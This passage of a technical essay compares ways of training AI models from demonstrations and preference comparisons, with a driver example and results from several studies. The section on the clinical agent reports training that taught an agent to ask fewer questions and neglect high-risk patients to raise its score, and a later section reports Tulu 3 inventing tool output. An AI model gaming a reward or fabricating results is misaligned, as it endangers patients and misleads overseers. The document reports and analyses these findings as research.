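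Coverage explains the average arithmetic result well enough. If all problems are equally hard, a 13.80 percent chance of success in two attempts implies about a 45 percent chance in eight, so many groups would have contained a right answer. Coverage doesn't explain the result for the worst set of demonstrations. The model trained on that set solved problems less often than Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation, yet it recovered almost completely.

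A likely reason is that what the model learned from one arithmetic problem could help it solve thousands of others. Over 40,000 steps with eight attempts each, even a success rate of 0.02 percent per attempt would yield about 64 right answers. Demonstrations with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer did the most damage before reinforcement learning, but a model that copied them mainly needed one general correction, which was to report the number it had already worked out. There was only one quotation, so the model could not learn from success on similar ones.

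The clinical agent had a different problem. If its 21 percent rate of ordering emergency treatment held for high-risk patients, about 85 percent of groups of eight would include that action at least once. But the agent also had to ask the right questions to earn an expert-grade score. High-risk patients were also rare, at 7 percent of the test cases. If the 300 training cases had the same mix, the agent could learn to handle emergencies from only about 21 of them. It could learn other behavior, such as asking fewer questions, from the other 279.

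Asking fewer questions also raises the average score. If training raised the average high-risk score from −0.285 to 0.83, the expert's score in the example, the overall average would rise by about 0.08, because 7 percent of patients are at high risk. Dropping three questions from every conversation would raise it by 0.09, provided the decisions stayed as good.

Murphy and Saenz saw this kind of shortcut in another of their tasks, in which the agent reviewed requests to refill prescriptions. Fine-tuning had taught it to check carefully. Ordinary GRPO then cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, while its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The training reward there was the same as the test score, so the agent really did earn more by becoming less careful. (This was also a single run, with seven high-risk cases.)

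The shortcut explanation fits the failed emergency repair less well. Both methods lowered the agent's average test score, so neither found a shortcut that raised the score under the test's rules. The bonus and the separate rewards may have steered training away from improving the test score, or 60 steps may have been too few. Murphy and Saenz's broader conclusion, that training can favour an easier behaviour over a rare good one nearby, is plausible, but this experiment can't isolate the cause.

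### What pretraining had already supplied

Wrong arithmetic demonstrations are easier to undo if the model learned arithmetic before it saw them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For instance, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60 percent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30 percent.

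Before reinforcement learning, Qwen tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviors, it caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which agrees with the later arithmetic study.

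However, examples with empty reasoning left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, and similar examples made Qwen stop exploring the useful habits, so "form" can't mean layout alone. Three bare lines were enough for OLMo on school word problems, probably because it could already reason through many of them, but Llama needed demonstrations of how to search. Qwen's case is more worrying for an engineer because the demonstrations removed habits it had learned in pretraining, and reinforcement learning didn't restore them.

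Pretraining can even compensate for a faulty reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that reinforcement learning rewarded the mistake. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. When reward training undoes faulty demonstrations, the model's earlier knowledge may therefore contribute as much as the reward.

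### When comparisons supply the reward

The arithmetic study is close to an ideal case for keeping the roles of demonstrations and reward separate. Imitation stopped before reward training began, the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01), and the reward came from a rule that had the correct answer to every problem. Poor demonstrations did more lasting harm in Enduro and Breakout, where they continued to shape the policy or had entered the reward data.

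Some of the lessons should also apply when the reward is learned from comparisons. The policy's coverage matters regardless of who or what assigns the score. Rare cases will still produce few updates, and shortcuts that a judge tends to rate highly will still become more common.

The near-complete recovery is harder to achieve when the reward is learned from comparisons. A rule can score a right answer correctly the first time it appears, but a reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour that nobody compared. If the comparisons only cover the behaviour of a clone that never orders emergency treatment, they will lack examples of it, just as the demonstrations did. The judge may also share the demonstrator's mistake, as when a driver who thinks tailgating is normal doesn't mark a clip down for it.

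In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) directly tested whether training on comparisons can undo faulty demonstrations. In one version, a 2-billion-parameter language model wrote faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from them. The larger model did better than the smaller one but copied some of its mistakes. Ye and colleagues then trained the larger model further with DPO, using comparisons from either a judge that knew the correct answers or a judge built on the same small model that had written the demonstrations.

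With the judge that had the correct answers, DPO improved on the faulty start, and the improvement was larger when β was small enough to let the policy move far from the clone. With the unreliable judge, DPO improved little or not at all on fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 35.9 percent after one round of comparisons to 34.1 percent after four. DPO helped in this case only within a narrow range of β, because a smaller β let the policy learn the judge's errors and a larger one kept it too close to the clone to unlearn the demonstrator's errors.

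Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that comparisons can correct bad demonstrations, and also that they may not when both come from the same weak source. The experiments used only DPO, not PPO with a separate reward model, which could generalize differently.

They also tested the method with workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and about 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. DPO improved a 70-billion-parameter model trained on these hasty answers. The early gains were quick when the penalty was weak, but improvement then stalled. This pattern looked more like the runs with the reliable judge, perhaps because people can compare two answers fairly well even when they don't have time to write a good one.

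Accidental faults can also survive a full training pipeline. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tulu 3 to its fine-tuning data. Its developers had fine-tuned it, then trained it with DPO on comparisons, and then with verifiable rewards. One set of mathematics demonstrations often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 percent of its solutions called algebra software that Tulu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the finished model called the software 50 percent more often. It made up the software's output, and its accuracy fell.

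Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove the habit of inventing output, even though the reward checked the answers. Perhaps the invented output was right often enough to earn some reward, or the notation appeared too rarely in training for the habit to be corrected much. Murray and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could weaken or strengthen habits learned from demonstrations, though they call their evidence about later stages preliminary.

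### Repairing the demonstrations

If people have comparisons to spare, they can use them to fix the data that caused the problem. Ye and colleagues propose a method called iterative label refinement, which works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorized.
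3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace a limited share of the demonstrations, up to 15 percent in the main experiments, where the judge most confidently prefers the new answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model from scratch on the revised set, and repeat.

Starting from scratch keeps the final policy from inheriting the previous clone's errors through its weights or a KL penalty. With the same unreliable judge, accuracy rose from 36.5 percent after one round to 38.5 percent after three, then fell to 37.9 percent. Replacing demonstrations without the judge's comparisons made the model worse.

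In the human study, one hurried worker had described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker compared this with the model's correct explanation and chose the model's. One of the models still has to produce the better answer, so the method can't supply an emergency treatment that neither model ever produces.

Someone has to add the missing examples to fill gaps like that. Tulu 3 had learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently from about 250 demonstrations that corrected false claims about inventors. Murray and colleagues reduced such denials either by removing some of those demonstrations or by adding examples that accepted true claims.

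## Is it better to learn one reward from both sources?

The main alternative to giving demonstrations and comparisons separate roles is the single-likelihood design. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to older models of choice, including models of how people choose to travel around a city. DemPref used this design with a few hand-picked features, and a newer method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), applies it to neural networks.

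### How AIHF fits one reward

Li and colleagues proposed AIHF in the 2024 paper that describes the standard pipeline's result as a sum of two rewards. The objective has two levels:

$$\max_\theta\;\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(A)-r_\theta(B))\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

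The parameters θ belong to the reward model. The policy is the one that maximizes the current reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from an initial policy π<sub>0</sub>. A good reward has to predict the comparisons and produce a policy that is likely to do what the demonstrators did. The weight w<sub>1</sub> sets how much the demonstrations count. When it is zero, the problem splits into ordinary reward modelling and ordinary reinforcement learning.

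Solving this exactly would mean finding the best policy again after every small change to the reward, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward, using PPO or a similar method.
2. Draw one demonstration and one fresh behaviour from the policy.
3. Draw one comparison.
4. Adjust the reward model to raise the demonstration's score and lower the score of the policy's own behaviour. In the same step, raise the winner of the comparison relative to the loser.
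5. Repeat.

This resembles the automatic labels in the Atari study, but here the effect of the demonstrations fades as the policy matches them more closely. Once the car goes fast on nine trips in ten, as the driver did, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, though a better fit may exist elsewhere.

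### The driver's data in a joint fit

Suppose that the driver has recorded 100 trips, 10 of them careful, and has compared 100 pairs, choosing careful in 80. Set β to 1, let π<sub>0</sub> give both styles the same probability, and count each trip as much as each comparison. The probability that the policy drives carefully is then the same number as the Bradley–Terry probability that the driver prefers the careful clip. Call it p. The trips pull p towards 10 percent and the comparisons pull it towards 80 percent, and the best fit is where the pulls balance:

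$$100\,(0.1-p)+100\,(0.8-p)=0,\qquad p=\frac{10+80}{100+100}=45\%$$

The standard pipeline with the same β gives 31 percent, however much data there is. The joint fit depends on the counts:

| Recorded trips | Comparisons | Careful driving, joint fit | Careful driving, standard pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45% | 31% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 79% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11% | 31% |

With 100 trips, careful driving becomes the majority once the driver has made about 133 comparisons. The larger dataset determines which source prevails, so the engineer no longer has to choose between them.

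Pooling both sources is a good rule if they are noisy measurements of the same goal. Suppose the driver is indifferent, so that p should be 50 percent. An estimate from 100 trips alone, or from 100 comparisons alone, would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Pooling them reduces this to 3.5 points. Li and colleagues show that, in general, the variance is p(1 − p) divided by the total number of trips and comparisons, so each additional record from either source reduces it.

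It is a bad rule if one source is systematically wrong. If the driver speeds out of habit, another thousand trips will only make the estimate of that habit more precise. Counts also tend to reflect how easy the data were to collect. A car can log every trip automatically, while each comparison takes somebody's attention, so the trips could easily outnumber the comparisons a hundred to one. The joint fit would then produce a car that drives carefully on 11 percent of trips, even less than with the standard pipeline.

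An engineer can correct for this with w<sub>1</sub>, but then has to decide how much to trust each source. Both terms in the objective are averages, so the counts matter only if the engineer sets w<sub>1</sub> to the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, as the calculation above does implicitly. In one of their larger experiments, with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in a simplified version of the method. The average test score rose slightly as the weight fell, from 63.5 to 64.3 percent. (These weights have more effect than their size suggests, because the log-probability of a long answer is large in magnitude.) Joint training therefore still needs a setting that trades one source off against the other, but w<sub>1</sub> does this explicitly, unlike β.

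The choice of π<sub>0</sub> matters too. If it is the driver's clone, the demonstrations count twice, once in the fit and once in the penalty. Careful driving then makes up only 20 percent of trips with 100 comparisons and 30 percent with 10,000, and more comparisons can't raise it above 31 percent. In Li and colleagues' language experiments, the initial policy was a fine-tuned model, and in some runs it had been fine-tuned on the same demonstrations that later helped train the reward.

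A more flexible model of the driver could reconcile the two sources. Zeng and colleagues describe people as maximizing reward minus a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. Suppose that the driver's default is to drive carefully on one trip in 37, and that the reward for careful driving is log 4 higher than for fast driving, as the comparisons imply. At β = 1, the default odds of 1 to 36 become 1 to 9, which matches the recordings. A single reward that favours careful driving then explains both sources. But the engineer can't infer the default from the recordings, because a weaker habit of driving fast, combined with a real taste for speed, would produce the same trips. Choosing a default would therefore mean assuming whether the driver prefers speed, which the data were supposed to settle.

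### What AIHF's experiments tested

Li and colleagues first used small Pythia language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and a public set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. They took 10,000 of the winning answers as demonstrations. A separate public reward model scored the results, which for the policy with 1 billion parameters were:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
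|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Direct AIHF is the simplified version, which adds a cloning loss to DPO and has no separate reward model. Full AIHF did much better than the standard pipeline, especially when comparisons were scarce. It also stayed closer to the cloned policy, presumably because its reward was learned from the demonstrations as well as the comparisons.

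The gains were smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over six standard tests, the fine-tuned starting model scored 59.5 percent, DPO 63.2, Direct AIHF 64.3 and full AIHF 64.8. Direct AIHF, which just continues to imitate during preference training, therefore achieved about two thirds of full AIHF's lead over DPO. AIHF's reward model also did slightly better than an ordinary one on a reward benchmark, averaging 72.6 percent against 71.2. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 69.2 to 76.8 percent, while scores on ordinary and difficult chat fell a little.

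The most striking result comes from three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". Here the standard pipeline began with a good clone and reinforcement learning failed to improve it. AIHF began with a random policy and ended well ahead. The quality of the data suggests why. These are the average true rewards:

| Robot | Losing behaviour in comparisons | Winning behaviour in comparisons | Demonstrations |
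|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 |
| Cheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 |
| Walker | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 |

The comparisons trained the reward model to distinguish poor movement from mediocre movement, but improving the clone required distinguishing good movement from better movement. AIHF's reward model was also trained on the demonstrations, so it had some information about what good movement looks like. This is an advantage when the comparisons are old or come from weaker policies. However, the standard pipeline couldn't collect comparisons of the clone's own behaviour, as the Atari program did to keep its reward model useful. The experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred fresh comparisons would have closed the gap.

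It also doesn't test what happens when demonstrations and comparisons conflict. The researchers trained an expert on each robot's true reward, then used its best behaviour as demonstrations and its earlier, weaker behaviour for the comparisons. An experiment on generating positive film reviews used the same method. In the Pythia experiments, every demonstration had won a comparison, so the two sources were bound to agree. Only the model with 7 billion parameters learned from two independently collected datasets. These might have disagreed systematically, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

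This kind of agreement may also explain an encouraging result in the companion paper, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Li and colleagues trained models only on the winning answers from the same set of chatbot comparisons. On the test data, methods that learned a reward from these answers gave winning answers a higher probability than losing ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gave them a lower probability. Demonstrations can evidently contain a lot of information about preferences, at least when they are answers that people preferred.

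### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, the method by Brown and colleagues that ranks demonstrations above everything the program does, treats comparisons as rankings too. People can also supply examples of failure, which rank below every attempt. For each behaviour τ that ranks above something, the model assigns the probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'\text{ ranked below }\tau}e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

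R is the reward and β here is a rationality coefficient, as in DemPref. With a single behaviour ranked below τ, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 1, if a demonstration has a reward of 2 and three attempts each have a reward of 0, the formula gives the demonstration a 71 percent chance of coming first. The method adjusts the reward to make all the observed rankings as likely as possible, trains the policy on that reward, collects new comparisons and repeats.

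Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with a sequential method that first learned a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned that reward on comparisons. The table shows the average true reward over 16 runs. For the sequential method, it shows the best-performing setting on each task. The runs in the demonstrations-only columns used twice as many demonstrations.

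| Task | LEOPARD, both sources | Sequential method, both sources | LEOPARD, demonstrations alone | Inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 5,020 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −34 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 3,000 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD easily outperformed the other method in every task when both sources were available. The other method used the demonstrations to train the reward and never cloned them, so it isn't the separate-roles design. Its poor scores suggest that fine-tuning a reward on comparisons can erase what it learned from demonstrations. A cloned policy could lose its skills in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

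Adding comparisons didn't reliably help LEOPARD either. It scored higher with demonstrations alone in Lunar Lander and Ant, though the results varied so much between runs that most of these differences could be due to chance.

All the feedback was synthetic. Brown and colleagues trained the demonstrators on the true reward and drew the outcome of each comparison at random, with probabilities that depended on differences in the same reward. In Cliff Walking, they used a version of the reward that also gave credit for getting closer to the goal. The simulated judge made many mistakes, but they were random, so more data would average them out. The experiment didn't include people whose demonstrations conflict with their preferences, such as a driver who speeds but would rather have a careful car.

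When the two sources really conflict, ranking demonstrations above all attempts creates another risk. Brown and colleagues note that demonstrations usually look quite different from the program's own behaviour, so the two are easy to tell apart. A reward model could therefore rank the driver's trips above all of the car's by detecting some irrelevant feature of human driving, such as jerky steering. It could also fit the comparisons by scoring careful trips higher among the car's own. One reward would then appear to fit both datasets, but the car would learn to steer jerkily.

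### Imitating only where it helps

A less drastic option is to leave demonstrations out of the reward but let them keep guiding the policy while it learns. The Atari program did this with the margin loss, which held it back in Enduro. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* adds a filter that switches imitation off where it seems to do harm:

$$L=\sum_i \big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

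The squared term measures how far the policy's action in a recorded situation s<sub>i</sub> is from the demonstrator's action a<sub>i</sub>. The bracket equals 1 if the learned Q-value of the demonstrator's action is higher than that of the policy's own action, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the driver took a junction fast and the value function gives careful driving a higher value, the car does not copy that part of the recording. It does copy the driver in situations where it was about to leave the road.

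The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that stacked blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. With the method, the arm stacked three blocks in 99 percent of attempts. Cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 1 percent, no better than cloning alone. The cloned policy lost its skills almost at once because reinforcement learning adjusted it using an untrained value function. Training in separate stages can therefore fail badly, but this is a problem with this kind of algorithm, and language-model pipelines that use PPO and a KL penalty evidently avoid it.

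The benefit of the filter itself is less clear. It sped up learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers, where the researchers were able to do only one or two runs per method. They also used a reward computed by a rule. With a learned reward, the filter would be only as good as the reward model. In Private Eye, where the expert played well and the learned reward was poor, a filter could have switched off imitation when it would have helped most. Still, when the values are accurate, the filter is closer than a KL penalty to the original intention that demonstrations should help the policy learn and have no influence once it has found something better.

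Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, have a more elaborate way of deciding when imitation helps. Their method, BRIDGE, trains a language model on a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning while a second copy practises with reinforcement learning alone. A small add-on set of parameters, the "teacher", learns to increase

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta,w)+\lambda\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta,w)-J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta,w)\big]$$

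J<sub>SFT</sub> measures how well the model imitates the demonstrations, and J<sub>RL</sub> is the model's reward minus a KL penalty. The mixture-trained model has parameters θ, the copy has parameters θ̂, and both share the teacher's parameters w. The bracket is the extra reward that the mixture earns over reinforcement learning alone, so this term trains the teacher to make imitation useful for earning reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

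| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 27.9% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 32.2% | 21.8% | 42.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 32.2% | 18.9% | 45.5% |
| Both at once, fixed mixture | 29.4% | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| BRIDGE | 36.0% | 24.7% | 49.9% |

In a preliminary test, a fixed equal mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning earned less reward than either reinforcement learning alone or the two-stage pipeline. It also did worse than both on the two Qwen models in the table, though it beat the pipeline on Llama. Switching off the teacher's updates in BRIDGE lowered its accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 49.9 to 40.3 percent, about the same as the fixed mixture. So BRIDGE's advantage comes from selecting useful imitation, and running imitation and reinforcement learning together can be worse than keeping them separate.

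BRIDGE was also robust to random errors in the reward. When Chen and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the rewards, reinforcement learning alone fell from 32.2 to 13.9 percent on the smaller Qwen model, while BRIDGE fell only from 36.0 to 32.9. Good demonstrations can apparently make up for a noisy reward. But random reversals don't imitate the errors of a learned reward, which are often systematic and which the policy learns to exploit. Chen and colleagues also tested only tasks with checkable answers.

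Other work casts some doubt on the case for combined training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two-stage pipeline with a range of methods that blend imitation and reinforcement learning. The pipeline did better with less computation, even when its reinforcement learning was cut from 500 rounds to 50. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that CurioSFT followed by reinforcement learning also beat three single-stage hybrids. These results are a reason to ask how strong the two-stage baseline was in any paper that reports beating it, including Chen and colleagues'. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* adds that combined methods have their own complexities.

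### When to keep the jobs apart

A joint fit can hide a conflict that separate models would make easy to find. With 100 trips and 100 comparisons, the driver's joint reward implies a 45 percent chance of choosing the careful clip, but the driver chose it 80 percent of the time. An engineer who looks only at the total loss may attribute the poor fit to noise, while checking the comparisons separately would show that the reward predicts them worse than a coin toss. If only the comparisons train the reward model, the engineer can use it to score the recorded trips and will find that nine in ten have the lower-scoring style.

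An engineer could also learn a separate reward from each source and compare the two. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, using a small set of interpretable features of each answer. They use it to improve the policy, but an engineer could check it against a similar reward learned from comparisons to see which features the two differ on. For the driver, the two rewards would presumably differ on speed and might be the same on almost everything else.

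Joint training also takes more computation. The reward model has to be trained on new samples from a policy that is still learning, so reinforcement learning has to run inside reward training. Li and colleagues couldn't run the PPO version of AIHF at 7 billion parameters on their eight GPUs, so they used a form of DPO instead. When the two sources have separate roles, a developer can replace the reward model without touching the demonstrations. Combined training of the policy alone isn't necessarily slower. BRIDGE used more memory than the two-stage pipeline, but on the smaller Qwen model it took 6.9 hours and the pipeline took 12.3, mainly because the pipeline's fine-tuning stage had taught the model to write very long answers.

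The case for learning one reward from both sources is strongest when a skilled demonstrator is pursuing the same goal as the judge and comparisons are scarce or cover only weak behaviour, as with Private Eye and the simulated robots. Separate roles are better when demonstrations are plentiful but reflect habit, clumsy controls or a different purpose, as with the Reddit users who summarized their posts for people who could already read the full posts. Separate roles work best if people can keep comparing what the policy does.

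An engineer often won't know which situation applies, but can find out with fairly little effort by including some recorded trips among the clips that people compare, much as Stiennon and colleagues had raters judge the posters' own summaries. If the driver usually prefers the careful clips to recordings of their own fast trips, the recordings shouldn't count as evidence of the driving style they want, though they can still teach the car to hold a lane.
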